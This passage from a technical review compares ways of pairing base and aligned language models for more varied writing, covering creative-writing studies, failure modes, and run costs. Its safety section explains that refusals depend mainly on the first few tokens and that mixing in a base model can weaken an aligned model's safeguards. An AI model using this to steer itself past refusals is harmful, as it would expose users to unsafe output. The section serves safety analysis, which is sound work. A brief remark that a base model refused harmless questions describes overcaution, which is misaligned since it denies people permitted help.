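| Tulu, after reinforcement | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's aligned version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

For the poetry test, West and Potts had three 70B models write four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. Each topic had its own contest, with five poems from each model. Online raters compared random pairs of poems, judging in separate sets of comparisons which poem was more original, which was more pleasant and which they preferred. The table shows how many of the four contests each model won.

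| Model | Most original | Most pleasant | Most preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta's aligned version | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu, fully aligned | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the published examples, both aligned models wrote about the aroma of coffee in the morning. The base model wrote about brain chemistry and ended with "Kicked inside my synapses; wake up brain!"

If the three models were equally likely to win, the base model would have a 1 in 81 chance of winning all four originality contests. Its four wins are fairly good evidence for such a small test, but the rankings are rough because, with 60 comparisons among 15 poems, each poem appeared in only eight on average. Raters may also have counted some strangeness as originality.

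People's preference for a poem had almost no correlation with its originality (a rank correlation of −0.08) and a modest one with its pleasantness (0.34). The base model's poems were usually unpopular, with a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15, but the best of five could compete, and one poem won a contest. This is a reason to use a base model when someone is willing to read several attempts and keep one.

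Results also depend on who judges the writing. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 writers with graduate training competed against three language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. Expert judges preferred the human writing in 82.7% of comparisons when the models worked from prompts alone, but lay judges consistently preferred the AI writing. Preference training that relies on lay raters could therefore steer a model away from what experts value.

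Base models are also much more predictable than professional writers, though usually less so than aligned models. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) measured how much more surprising professional writers' continuations of a text were than the models' own. Instruction tuning significantly widened this gap in 18 to 20 of 22 combinations of model family and dataset. On writing from the *New Yorker*, the gap was already 2.18 for the base version of OLMo 2 7B and 2.17 for that of Llama 3.1 8B. Tuning raised it to 3.02 for OLMo but hardly changed it for Llama (2.13), the model family that also gained least from conformative decoding.

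### Why another poetry test favoured the aligned model

In the Switch Generation experiments by Feng and colleagues, the aligned model scored highest on a poetry task taken from West and Potts. It scored 77.70, compared with 49.45 for the fine-tuned model and 24.55 for the base model. The two trained switchers scored 70.90 and 70.25, so letting the other checkpoints write part of the poem lowered the score by about 7 points.

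The results probably differ because the two studies measured different things. Feng and colleagues used accuracy, word overlap or reward-model scores, depending on the task. A poem has no correct answer, so they probably scored poems with a reward model, which is trained on people's preferences. Their result would then correspond to West and Potts's preference ratings, where the typical base-model poem also did badly, and would provide little evidence about originality.

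The set-ups differed in other ways that hurt the base model:

- Feng and colleagues used 8B models. West and Potts ran their contests only with 70B models because those were much better at the task.
- West and Potts sampled until they had 20 poems of the right length from each model, which discarded many failed attempts.
- Feng and colleagues used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 70%, which removes the less likely words that might make a poem original.
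- A contest depends on each model's best poems, whereas an average includes its worst.

The two results are compatible if base models write mostly poor poems and a few unusual good ones. The lower scores for switching could mean that the poems are worse or merely less conventional, and a single preference score can't show which.

### Writing essays with each kind of model

A base model can also make suggestions while a person writes. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced writers to write short argumentative essays on ten topics, such as what students most need to learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with base GPT-3, and one with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. The order and topics were random. The writers completed 100 essays in each condition.

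Pressing a key brought up five possible continuations, which the writer could accept, edit or ignore. Writers had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay. They accepted about 70% of suggestions from either model.

Padmakumar and He compared the essays' content by having another model summarise each one as a list of key points, usually about seven. They measured how much the wording of these lists overlapped between essays on the same topic. They also merged similar points and counted how many distinct ones remained.

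| | Alone | With base GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the text written by the model | 0% | 35.6% | 32.5% |
| Similarity of essays' key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct key points, after merging similar ones | 79.2% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
| Distinct five-word phrases | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than those written with GPT-3 or alone, while essays written with GPT-3 didn't differ significantly from those written alone. Padmakumar and He used the platform's keystroke records to trace the source of the lost diversity. People's own points were equally varied with either model, but the points InstructGPT contributed were more alike than GPT-3's. The five suggestions InstructGPT offered at a time also overlapped more (0.20, against 0.11 for GPT-3).

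The differences are small, however, and GPT-3 may also have reduced diversity slightly. Its effect wasn't significant, but essays written with it fell between the other two groups on all nine measures of distinct phrases and key points. OpenAI had also built this version of InstructGPT on a newer base model, so feedback training wasn't the only difference between the two models.

Both models are now obsolete, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with a current base model. Recent experiments study other questions about assistants. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) compares writing with no AI, with one general assistant and with two assistants in different roles. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) puts a person at different stages of a mostly automated writing process to see whether that person's influence remains after the later steps.

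Idea generation has a similar problem. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which each person using ChatGPT produced more ideas, but the group's ideas became more alike because the model suggested similar things to different users. Suggestions from a base model should vary more, but none of these experiments tested one for idea generation.

The closest evidence comes from one test of BACo on open-ended chat requests, with a 70B Llama model. Wang and colleagues adjusted BACo to match the reward score of min-p, another sampling method. They considered answers genuinely diverse if their similarity was below 0.6. This was true of 15% of BACo's answers, compared with 8% for min-p and 5% for nucleus sampling, so most of BACo's answers were still quite similar.

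### Measuring variety in longer stories

Two stories can differ in every sentence and still have the same structure. To measure variety in structure, Wang and colleagues gave the models the start of a film plot, up to its first turning point, had them finish the story, and compared the results in two ways.

The first uses the positions of five turning points. If turning point $k$ comes at a fraction $r_k$ of the way through one story and $r'_k$ of the way through another, the distance between the stories is

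$$D = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} |r_k - r'_k|$$

Suppose one story has its turning points at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of its length, and another has them at 10%, 35%, 60%, 75% and 95%. The differences are 0, 10, 10, 0 and 5 points, which average 5 points, so the distance is 0.05. The diversity score is the average distance over all pairs of stories.

The second measure tracks emotional arousal, or how intense the story is at each point. A judge model rates sentences at regular intervals, and the program fits a smooth curve through the ratings. It then compares each pair of curves by KL divergence, which is larger when the curves differ more.

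Both measures ignore what happens in the stories. A heist story and a love story with the same pacing would have a distance of zero, and the same plot told at two speeds would count as varied. KL divergence also depends on which curve comes first, so the order of the stories can affect the arousal score.

Wang and colleagues report that BACo's stories were substantially more varied than the aligned model's on both measures, at comparable quality. They show this in trade-off curves but give no figure for the size of the gain. They measured quality by perplexity under the aligned model, so "comparable quality" means that the stories were about equally predictable to that model. They did not have people rate the stories, which they considered too long for raters to compare in groups.

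The results for the same film plots were weaker on the standard measures. Coverage is the area under a method's trade-off curve, and Dominance is the method's share of the best trade-offs.

| Method | Coverage: meaning | Coverage: overall | Dominance: meaning | Dominance: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.153 | 0.152 | 28.1% | 27.2% |
| Aligned model | 0.106 | 0.194 | 41.2% | 44.4% |
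| Nudging | 0.194 | 0.199 | 6.5% | 8.1% |
| BACo | 0.174 | 0.271 | 24.2% | 20.3% |

BACo had the highest overall Coverage, but Nudging did better on variety of meaning, and each of the two models alone supplied more of the best trade-offs than BACo did. BACo may well vary a story's pacing more than its content. Its benefit for long stories also seems uncertain, because in tests by Sahu and colleagues it made plots more varied with some models and less varied with others.

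### How writers use base models directly

Some writers work with a base model themselves and act as the selector. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) described language models as generators of many possible continuations, and tested a writing interface of this kind with GPT-3. The best-known version is Loom, which stores a text as a branching tree. In the *Loom plugin for Obsidian*, made for a note-taking program, the process is roughly as follows:

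1. The writer places the cursor in the text and presses a key combination.
2. The model produces several continuations from that point, and the program adds each to the tree as a new branch.
3. The writer reads them, picks one and continues from there, or returns to an earlier point and tries again.

Choosing among several continuations makes a base model's unreliability easier to manage. If one continuation in three is usable, the chance of getting ten usable passages in a row without selection would be 1 in 59,049. With five continuations to choose from at each step, at least one would be usable 87% of the time, and the writer could ask for more when none is. The writer would read between 50 and 60 passages to keep ten.

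The judge's taste narrows the results in any form of selection, but here the judge is the writer. The method also fits West and Potts's findings, since it lets a writer keep a rare good passage and discard the rest.

In text-completion fiction tools such as AI Dungeon and NovelAI, the model continues the user's story, and the user can edit the result or request another version. The user can also keep notes about characters and setting, which the program adds to the prompt. These tools often use models fine-tuned on fiction, so users' experiences with them may not apply to plain base models.

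Most writers' accounts of these methods are personal testimony without a comparison group. West and Potts report that the editors of *I Am Code*, a 2023 book of AI poetry, believe model-written poems got worse as models became more aligned. That matches the originality ratings, but editors who choose the best poems from many attempts will value a model's occasional successes more than its average.

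Suitable base models can also be hard to get. A comment on *The Compleat Cybornaut*, a LessWrong guide to working with base models, quotes OpenAI as offering GPT-4's base version only to a limited group of researchers. Open-weight base models are easier to obtain, but recent ones may already behave partly like assistants. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) describes a fiction model built on Ministral 3 14B Base. Its developers chose a base model because assistant habits can turn a story into explanation or moral commentary. After training only on material for writing books, the model still solved about half of a set of school mathematics problems presented as instructions. The developers suspect that the base model had seen instruction data and are considering an older one.

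### What the prompt has to supply

A base model needs a prompt that looks like the start of the text the writer wants. If the prompt is "Write a gloomy story about a lighthouse", the model may continue with a list of other writing exercises. A prompt with a title, an author's name and a first sentence is more likely to produce a story.

Peeperkorn and colleagues prompted base models with the story idea, then the words "The story is as follows:" and the opening of a human-written story. Their stories all began differently, so a writer who reuses one opening would probably get less varied stories than they did.

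A longer framing document can also set the style. In *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing*, the essayist Gwern Branwen proposes a reusable prompt with a full style manual, sample questions and answers, instructions for generating ideas, and "anti-examples". To make an anti-example, a writer has a chatbot suggest edits to a good passage, which push it towards the chatbot's usual style, and then presents the change in reverse, from the chatbot's version to the original. The proposal comes without test results, and such a long, detailed prompt may itself narrow the output.

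### Does an aligned editor flatten the voice?

A writer can have an aligned model polish a base-model draft instead of doing it by hand. Synthetic-data generation uses the same draft-and-refine method, but in fiction the draft's unusual wording may be the part most worth keeping. Branwen's anti-examples rely on the observation that a chatbot's edits make prose sound like a chatbot wrote it.

Measurements of aligned models' own writing support the same conclusion. Nik Khah and Bahreini used a model from a different family to measure how predictable stories were before and after alignment. The aligned OLMo 2 models' stories were 7 to 9% less surprising per token than the base model's, and for Zephyr the difference was 24 to 25%. An aligned editor that rewrites whole sentences would probably make a base model's draft more predictable too, but to a lesser degree, because the draft still determines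 much of the content.

The evidence from rewriting synthetic data and online posts is mixed, perhaps because the effect depends on how much the editor can change. If so, it may be better to ask the editor only to correct errors and mark passages to cut.

None of these studies tests voice in fiction directly. In a suitable experiment, an aligned model would edit base-model stories under both light and heavy instructions, and readers would then try to match each edited story with its original or with others by the same simulated author. Expert readers would be especially useful because they disagreed strongly with lay judges in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study. Fine-tuning the models on an author's complete works in that study shifted the experts from preferring human writing to preferring AI writing 62% of the time. A writer who wants one particular voice and has enough examples of it may therefore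 do better to train a model on that voice than to have an assistant edit a base model's drafts.

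## What quality and safety problems return with the base model?

A writer who works with a base model by hand throws out its bad passages before anyone else reads them, but an automatic method needs rules to catch them. The method also has to work with a model that has had little or no training in refusing requests.

### Repetition, drift and false statements

Fei and colleagues give two typical examples from the base version of Llama-2-70B. In one, a girl eats one slice of an apple, her sister eats one more than she does, and her brother eats one more than the sister. The model added 1 + 1 + 1 to get a total of 3, then repeated the question. In the other, a user asks whether making people change their passwords every few months improves security. The model called this a waste of time and money, then made up and answered another question about protecting passwords. With nudging, where a small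 aligned model supplies words when the base model is uncertain, the system correctly answered 6 slices to the apple problem and stopped.

The base version of Llama-3.1-8B drifts in a similar way. When Feng and colleagues gave it a multiple-choice question about two passages on a prehistoric comet impact, it wrote another exam question with answer options. Pretraining doesn't teach a model to stop after one answer, so BACo and nudging use the aligned model to end the response. Base models can also copy from their prompts. For example, BARE's base model repeated phrases from its LiveCodeBench examples.

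Mixing the two models can add faults that neither has alone. A base model and its aligned version sometimes split the same text into different tokens, especially around punctuation and rare words, so switching models in the middle of a word could garble it. Wang and colleagues prevent this by allowing switches only between words.

False statements are harder to catch because they can appear in fluent answers. In the Switch Generation paper's opening example, about Glenn Strange, an actor who played Frankenstein's monster, the combined models gave *House of Frankenstein* as the answer. But they also said Strange played the monster in the original *Frankenstein*, when it was Boris Karloff. A test that checks only the final answer would miss this error. It may not come from the base model, since aligned models make such mistakes too. In another of the paper's examples, the aligned model placed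 the temptation of Christ on the Mount of Olives instead of the Mount of Temptation.

Test scores suggest that adding a base model doesn't have to make answers less truthful. The table gives results from Feng and colleagues on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and on AbstainQA, which tests whether a model declines to answer when it should.

| Percentage correct | TruthfulQA | AbstainQA |
|---|---|---|
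| Base model | 10.4 | 62.9 |
| Fine-tuned model | 30.6 | 49.4 |
| Aligned model | 29.0 | 44.4 |
| Equal logit merging of all three | 9.1 | 12.9 |
| Switcher trained on the task | 39.2 | 74.2 |

The base model's 10% on TruthfulQA is probably below chance, so many of its failures may be answers that named no option rather than answers that chose a false one. On AbstainQA, it did best of the three models used alone. The trained switcher beat all three on both tests, while logit merging did worse than all three, so how the models are combined matters more here than whether a base model is included.

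Even a good combination loses some correct answers. In an analysis of TruthfulQA, AbstainQA and BIG-Bench Hard, 10.7% of problems were solved by Switch Generation but by none of the three models alone. Another 8.2% were solved by at least one of the models but not by Switch Generation, for a net gain of 2.5%.

### How one odd word can spoil an answer

An aligned model learns to continue answers written in an assistant's style, either good examples or its own attempts. Its next-token probabilities are most reliable when the text so far resembles those answers. A word from the base model can make the text too different from them.

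If the base model contributes a word that has a probability of 0.1% under the aligned model, the aligned model would have written that word only once in 1,000 attempts. Its training therefore included hardly any examples of how to continue from there. After two such words, the aligned model would have written the same text about once in a million attempts. It still computes probabilities for the next token, but it has had little training on text like this.

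One example is the truncated joke mentioned earlier, "Here's one for ya." The program switched models after the full stop, and Wang and colleagues think the second model couldn't continue coherently and gave a high probability to ending the answer. Other answers in the same set opened with a phrase such as "Here's a groan-inducing dad joke for you" and a colon, which leads into a joke. The router in this example used only the base model's top probability. The best router also has the punctuation rule, so it would have let the aligned model choose the punctuation mark, which might have been a colon.

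### Early stopping and its fix

Wang and colleagues found that answers stop early more often as the threshold rises and the base model writes more of the words. In their example of a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the story had five sentences after its introduction at thresholds of 0.3 and below. It had four at 0.6 and three at 0.9, where it broke off just as the girl and the dog reached the park.

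BACo's main protection is its rule for ending answers. If either model draws an end marker where ending isn't the aligned model's most likely choice, the program discards the marker and draws again from the same model with the marker excluded. This prevents answers from ending early by chance. If every token had a 1% chance of ending the answer, 63% of answers would stop within 100 tokens.

Wang and colleagues suggest using length to detect answers that stop early despite the rule, as the joke did, and then starting them again. This takes little extra computation because the discarded answers are short. If one answer in ten stopped early, the program would need about 11% more attempts. But length reveals the problem only when a proper answer has to be long, as with an email but not a dog's name. Restarting also discards some unusual openings that could have led to good answers, so it may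 slightly reduce variety.

Early stopping also has an advantage when the text has become incoherent, because ending it is better than letting the base model repeat itself or write an endless list. The rule about endings can remove this advantage by making a model continue when it would otherwise have stopped.

### Checks on tasks with verifiable answers

To test whether BACo's variety made its answers less correct, Wang and colleagues also ran it on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, such as writing a minimum number of words. They varied BACo's threshold and the aligned model's temperature, then compared the resulting curves of variety and accuracy. On both tests, BACo's answers were more varied than the aligned model's at the same level of accuracy. On GSM8K, raising the aligned model's temperature lowered accuracy without adding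 much meaningful variety.

These results show that BACo is a better source of variety than temperature on such tasks. BACo may still solve fewer problems than the aligned model at its usual settings, because the curves can be compared at an accuracy below the aligned model's best. The extra variety may also include different wrong answers. If two methods each get 60% of their attempts right, the one with more varied mistakes will score higher on diversity. Karouzos and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring variety only among correct answers, and a similar measure for BACo would be more informative.

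In the Switch Generation experiments, random switching between segments did badly on mathematics. Mathematics is a demanding test for any form of switching because a wrong number early in a solution affects every later step, unlike an unexpected name early in a story, which does no harm.

BACo also did well on MT-Bench, which uses multi-turn conversations, where an odd reply could make the next one worse. Its Coverage, the area under the trade-off curve, was 0.681, compared with 0.320 for the aligned model, and it supplied 72.8% of the best trade-offs. However, these scores depend on automatic measures of quality, and people have not rated BACo's longer conversations. The reward model barely penalised the emails to Munich that ended in gibberish.

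### Why refusals depend on the opening

Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Qi and colleagues reported this in 2024, and later work builds on it. According to *ShallowDefend* (2026), aligned models differ from their base models almost exclusively at those positions. *SafeThinker* (2026) expresses the idea as an approximation that holds after some early position $T_0$:

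$$P_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \approx P_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \quad \text{for } t > T_0$$

Once an answer has begun as either a refusal or help, both models would continue it in much the same way. *Beyond Surface Alignment: Rebuilding LLMs Safety Mechanism* (2025), which is unrelated to Yang's dissertation of the same main title, cites evidence that the first refusal token usually comes within the first 20 tokens.

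*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that a base model trained on whole refusals learns little from most of the words after the opening. Language models tend to continue a text consistently, so even a base model will probably complete a refusal that begins "I'm sorry, but I can't".

The training signal can be much larger for the first word of a refusal than for a later one. A token with probability $p$ has a loss of $-\log p$, and the signal that raises its logit has size $1-p$. If the base model gives the first word a probability of 1% and a later word 95%, the losses are about 4.6 and 0.05, and the signals are 0.99 and 0.05.

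| | Probability before training | Loss | Size of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word of the refusal | 1% | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| Later word | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first word gets about 20 times as strong a signal as the later one, so training changes the opening a great deal and the rest very little. Because of the same consistency, an answer that has started to comply with a harmful request tends to keep complying. The paper argues that the weakness extends beyond the first few tokens.

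Mixing in an unaligned model can therefore weaken an aligned model's safeguards, a risk that Feng and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement.

How much safety protection remains depends largely on which model writes the start of the response. In Switch Generation, the aligned model writes the first 50 tokens, which is usually enough to establish a refusal. In nudging, the aligned model writes wherever the base model is uncertain, which tends to include the start. In BACo, only the first token is guaranteed to come from the aligned model, and the base model's share of the words is highest near the start.

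Conformative decoding, the truncated form of blending, should preserve confident refusals because its truncation excludes the base model wherever the aligned model is nearly certain. The same truncation limits variety at the start of ordinary answers. Peeperkorn and colleagues tested the method on stories, so its effect on refusals is an inference from how it works.

Some aligned models make their safety decision after the first few words. *ShallowDefend* trains a model to write an assessment of the request and then an explicit decision, which determines what kind of answer follows. The differences this training produces are spread over the assessment and peak near the decision. If a base model and an aligned model of this kind wrote an answer together, the aligned model would need to control everything up to the decision.

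### What the safety tests found

Feng and colleagues included CocoNot, a set of requests that a model should not simply fulfil. Some are unsafe, and others are incomplete or impossible to answer. A program looks for patterns of words to judge whether the model declined. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 requests handled correctly.

| Method | CocoNot |
|---|---|
| Base model | 11.9 |
| Fine-tuned model | 64.0 |
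| Aligned model | 53.1 |
| Equal logit merging | 16.7 |
| Proxy tuning (best model plus its difference from the worst) | 7.3 |
| RouteLLM (one model per request) | 57.6 |
| Greedy soup (averaged weights) | 66.0 |

Logit merging scored far below the three single models' average of 43.0%. The base model's influence could explain this if it can make an answer less likely to begin with a refusal. But proxy tuning scored even lower. If the base model ranked as the worst of the three, the formula pushed the output away from it, which should have produced more refusals. Some of these failures may therefore be garbled answers with no recognisable refusal. The base model's 11.9% needs the same caution, because a harmless, rambling answer would also count as a failure.

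The greedy soup's high score is weak evidence about base models because the soup may not include the base model. This method normally adds a model to the average only if doing so improves results on development data.

Switch Generation did much better than logit merging. Feng and colleagues report that its improvement over the baselines on CocoNot is statistically significant ($p < 0.01$). On 1,000 requests, a method would need to score about 71% to beat the greedy soup's 66.0% at that significance level. It probably helped that the aligned model writes the opening and that the switcher's training includes CocoNot requests, so the switcher can learn to avoid the base model for them. The benefit of that training may not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of unsafe requests.

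Fei and colleagues tested nudging on the safety questions in just-eval-instruct, a collection of open-ended requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. The nudged models were about as safe as fully aligned ones and much safer than the base models alone. A small aligned model can evidently supply enough of an answer to make a large base model refuse.

These results are compatible with the poor score for logit merging. In nudging and Switch Generation, the aligned model alone determines the tokens at some critical positions, whereas in equal merging the base model influences every token. The scoring methods also differ. GPT-4o reads the whole answer, so it can notice when an answer apologises and then helps anyway, which a search for typical refusal phrases might count as a refusal. GPT-4o might also rate a rambling, irrelevant answer as safe, while the search would count it as a failure.

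The nudging result is limited because Fei and colleagues used greedy decoding, so a continuation with a small probability never appears. People who use a base model for variety will sample at random and usually want many answers. If 1% of answers to a request were unsafe, a set of ten would have a 10% chance of containing at least one unsafe answer, and a set of fifty would have a 39% chance. Safety tests for these methods should therefore score whole sets of answers.

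A base model can also refuse too much. Fei and colleagues tried aligning base models with a fixed prompt containing three well-styled examples. With this prompt, the OLMo base model refused harmless questions and scored zero on a test about flipping coins. It averaged 16.2 on the 11 standard benchmarks with the prompt, compared with 40.8 with nudging.

Fei and colleagues add that they haven't thoroughly examined bias, hallucination or conflicts between people's values. Even if nudged models are as safe as an aligned model on one set of questions, that doesn't show how they treat different groups of people.

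### Toxic text and repeated training data

Refusal tests don't cover everything that alignment suppresses. A base model has learned from hateful and abusive text, and it may reproduce that style when a prompt resembles it. Proxy tuning eliminated toxic continuations in tests on Llama 2, but it applied the full effect of alignment. A weaker setting might preserve more variety but could let some toxic text return.

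The newer experiments on BACo and Switch Generation did not measure toxicity. Wang and colleagues note that, without safeguards, more diverse output might include more harmful text, and they consider this a risk of most methods that promote diversity. Average quality scores might not reveal such text, because one abusive answer in a hundred hardly changes an average.

A base model may also repeat passages from its training data, which can expose personal information or infringe copyright. Wang and colleagues expect BACo to add little risk beyond that of the models it uses. But because one of those is the base model, BACo could still be riskier than the aligned model alone. None of the studies of BACo, nudging and Switch Generation measured how often these systems reproduce training text.

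The design of each method suggests how likely it is to reproduce memorised text. A model that has memorised a passage is usually very confident about each next word. Under BACo's probability rule, the aligned model writes where the base model is confident, so the base model wouldn't reproduce a long passage alone, but the aligned model may have memorised the passage too and continue it. Nudging lets the base model write for as long as it stays confident, so it could reproduce a memorised passage without interruption. Selection could also return a whole memorised passage, because every word comes from the base model. An aligned rewrite would probably change the wording but might keep private facts.

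### Where each method places its last check

The methods also differ in what the aligned model can still do about a bad answer once the base model has written its part.

| Method | Last check | What it can do | Safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft-and-refine | Aligned model rewrites the whole draft | Remove or correct any passage | None for BARE |
| Selection | Aligned or reward model reads whole candidates | Reject an answer | None for the tandem method |
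| Conformative decoding | Aligned model limits the choice of each token | Block tokens it considers unlikely | None |
| BACo | Aligned model writes the first token and decides when to end | Prevent a bad start or an accidental ending | None |
| Nudging | Aligned model writes at uncertain points and ends the answer | Steer the answer as it develops | As safe as aligned models, judged by GPT-4o |
| Switch Generation | Aligned model writes the first and last segments | Set the direction and add a closing passage | Significant gain on CocoNot |

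Rewriting gives the aligned model the most control because it can delete what the base model wrote. This only helps if the aligned model detects the problem and its instructions allow the change. BARE's refiner had to keep the theme of each draft, which would be a poor instruction if the theme were harmful. A selector can't repair a candidate, but it can reject all of them if the program allows it. A best-of-$n$ rule always returns a candidate, even if all of them are unsafe, so a threshold is the better choice here.

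Control over the ending offers much less protection. In BACo, it determines only when the answer stops. In Switch Generation, the final segment can add a warning but can't remove an earlier passage. Users may also see each word as soon as the program generates it, in which case any check on the finished text comes too late.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes a way to check an unfinished answer for harmful content. The method inserts the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn into the middle of the text. The aligned model's internal state at that marker clearly indicates whether the text is harmful, and a simple linear classifier can detect this. The signal strengthens as the answer grows longer, but it is weak at ordinary tokens. In a combined system, the aligned model could run the same check on text the base model wrote. The published tests cover only single models, so this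 use would need its own evaluation.

Another option is to check the request before the base model writes anything. In *SafeThinker*, a gateway estimates the risk of each request. It refuses high-risk requests immediately, sends low-risk ones to a model with additional safety training, and applies closer control when the risk is uncertain. A similar gateway could reserve the base model for clearly harmless requests and send the rest only to the aligned model. This would lose little useful variety, since users rarely need a range of different refusals. But the gateway can misclassify a request, and even a harmless one can lead a base model to write something offensive, so it would still make sense to check the output.

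Wang and colleagues recommend using BACo with standard content filters or moderation, but they did not test that combination. They intend it for open-ended generation, not high-stakes or safety-critical uses. A strange suggestion is easy to ignore in a list of story ideas but could cause harm in medical advice.

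## What do two models cost to run?

Running a second model takes extra time and memory. The amount depends on whether the two models divide the work by whole texts or by single words, and on how often each has to process the other's output.

A language model reads all the prompt's tokens in parallel, then writes the answer one token at a time. Each run through the network is a forward pass. Reading takes far less time per token than writing. Rajput (2026), in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, timed a small Qwen3 model on prompts of about 655 tokens. The first token of the answer took 38 milliseconds when the model had to read the whole prompt and 30 milliseconds when it had only the last prompt token left to read. Much of a short pass is fixed work, such as fetching the model's weights from memory.

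In the table, $b$ and $a$ are the costs of writing one answer with the base and the aligned model, $j$ is the cost of judging an answer, and $p$ is the share of drafts the judge accepts.

| Design | Cost per finished answer |
|---|---|
| Draft-and-refine | $b + a$ |
| Selection | $(b + j)/p$ |
| Logit blending | $b + a$, with two forward passes for every token |
| Token-level routing | Between one and two forward passes per token |

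With two models of the same size, draft-and-refine and blending both take about twice as much compute as one model. Draft-and-refine can use less memory because it can generate all the drafts, unload the base model and then load the aligned one, while blending and routing need both models in memory throughout. For best-of-$n$ selection, $p$ is $1/n$, so the total compute is $n(b + j)$.

### The price of discarded drafts

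In the telecommunications pipeline from *Think Less, Label Better*, 3.4% of the base model's drafts on network faults passed the filter. When an aligned model rewrote the drafts first, 33.6% passed. If a draft, a rewrite and a judgement each cost one unit, the costs per accepted question-answer pair are

$$\frac{1+1}{0.034} \approx 59 \qquad\qquad \frac{1+1+1}{0.336} \approx 8.9$$

The extra step makes each usable pair about 85% cheaper. It would still save money even if a rewrite cost eight times as much as a draft and a judgement together.

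The same calculation for the aligned model alone, and for the questions about network standards, gives these costs:

| Units per accepted pair | Base only | Base, then rewrite | Aligned only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network faults | 59 | 8.9 | 2.6 |
| Network standards | 9.3 | 6.1 | 7.5 |

On the standards questions, two models cost less than the aligned model alone if drafting with either model and judging each cost one unit. But the base model has 14 billion parameters and the aligned one 8 billion. If a draft from the larger model costs 1.75 units, the two-model pipeline's cost rises to 7.6 units and it is no longer cheaper. Judging probably also costs more than one unit, because the filter scores each pair on four measures. A higher judging cost favours whichever pipeline has the higher acceptance rate. On seven A6000 graphics cards, generation took about 45 minutes and filtering another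 20.

Averages matter less to someone waiting for a single answer. A 95% chance of getting at least one accepted draft requires 87 drafts at an acceptance rate of 3.4%, but only 8 at 33.6%.

### BACo on one graphics card

Wang and colleagues timed BACo and competing methods on a single A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory, using the HuggingFace library for all of them. They describe their BACo implementation as a prototype not yet optimized for speed. The last column below is time multiplied by speed, which approximates the length of an answer.

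| Method | Seconds per sample | Tokens per second | Peak memory (GiB) | Tokens in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 9.8 | 40.0 | 15.1 | 390 |
| Half the answers from each model | 10.9 | 34.8 | 15.4 | 380 |
| BACo | 22.9 | 19.2 | 29.2 | 440 |
| Logit ensemble | 25.5 | 20.1 | 30.1 | 510 |
| In-context resampling | 90.5 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 370 |
| Paraphrase prompting | 117.9 | 3.3 | 15.1 | 390 |

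BACo took 2.3 times as long per answer as the aligned model and 2.1 times as long per token, so the prototype saved no time by routing. Its memory use nearly doubled because it keeps two 8-billion-parameter models loaded, and each model's weights take up about 15 GiB at two bytes per parameter.

The logit ensemble was slightly faster per token than BACo and took longer per answer only because its answers were longer. Their length, 510 tokens, is very close to the common limit of 512, and the time per answer varied by only half a second, compared with four or five seconds for BACo. Most of the ensemble's answers may therefore have run on until the program cut them off. If that also happened in the main experiments, it would help explain why the ensemble scored so badly there.

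The 90.5 seconds listed for in-context resampling seems to be the time for all ten answers, which the aligned model writes one after another in the same conversation. The model can write about 3,600 tokens in that time, enough for ten answers of 360 tokens, but the listed speed of 4.1 tokens per second counts only one answer. If the time does cover all ten, each answer took about 9 seconds, less than half of BACo's time. The same probably applies to paraphrase prompting.

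Wang and colleagues' comparison leaves out batching, in which a serving program generates many answers together. They give no batch size, and the speeds look like those of one answer at a time. Serving programs normally use batching because each pass then loads the weights once and adds a token to every answer. Ten answers to one prompt, the usual case for these methods, therefore take much less than ten times as long as one. Batching would speed up both BACo and the aligned model, but BACo has less memory available for it. The GPU has about 64 GB free after loading one model and 49 GB after loading two. BACo also needs working memory in both models for each conversation, so it could handle just under 40% as many conversations at once as the aligned model alone.

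### Why both caches have to stay current

That working memory is mostly the key-value cache. In every layer, a model computes two vectors for each token, a key and a value. When it generates a new token, it compares the new position with the keys of all earlier tokens to determine how much each token's value counts. The vectors for earlier tokens never change, so the program stores them in the cache. They depend on the model's weights, so the base and aligned models each need their own cache.

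When the base model takes over after the aligned model has written 20 tokens, it first has to process those tokens. If its cache covers all the earlier text, this takes one short pass. If the program has discarded the cache, the base model has to reread the whole text. In *CacheBridge*, Qu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this rereading delay when a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took over from a 14-billion-parameter one, with four H800 cards for each model. The delay was about 60 milliseconds for a text of 256 tokens and 400 milliseconds for 8,000. Over 50 such switches, rereading would add about 3 seconds to an answer at the shorter length and 20 seconds at the longer one.

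Even with current caches, very frequent switching saves no time, because a catch-up pass takes about as long as writing one token. If each model writes $k$ tokens on average before a switch, the time per token is roughly

$$1 + \frac{1}{k}$$

passes. Switching after every token costs two passes, and switching after every ten costs 1.1. The 50-token segments of Switch Generation come to 1.02, before adding the switcher.

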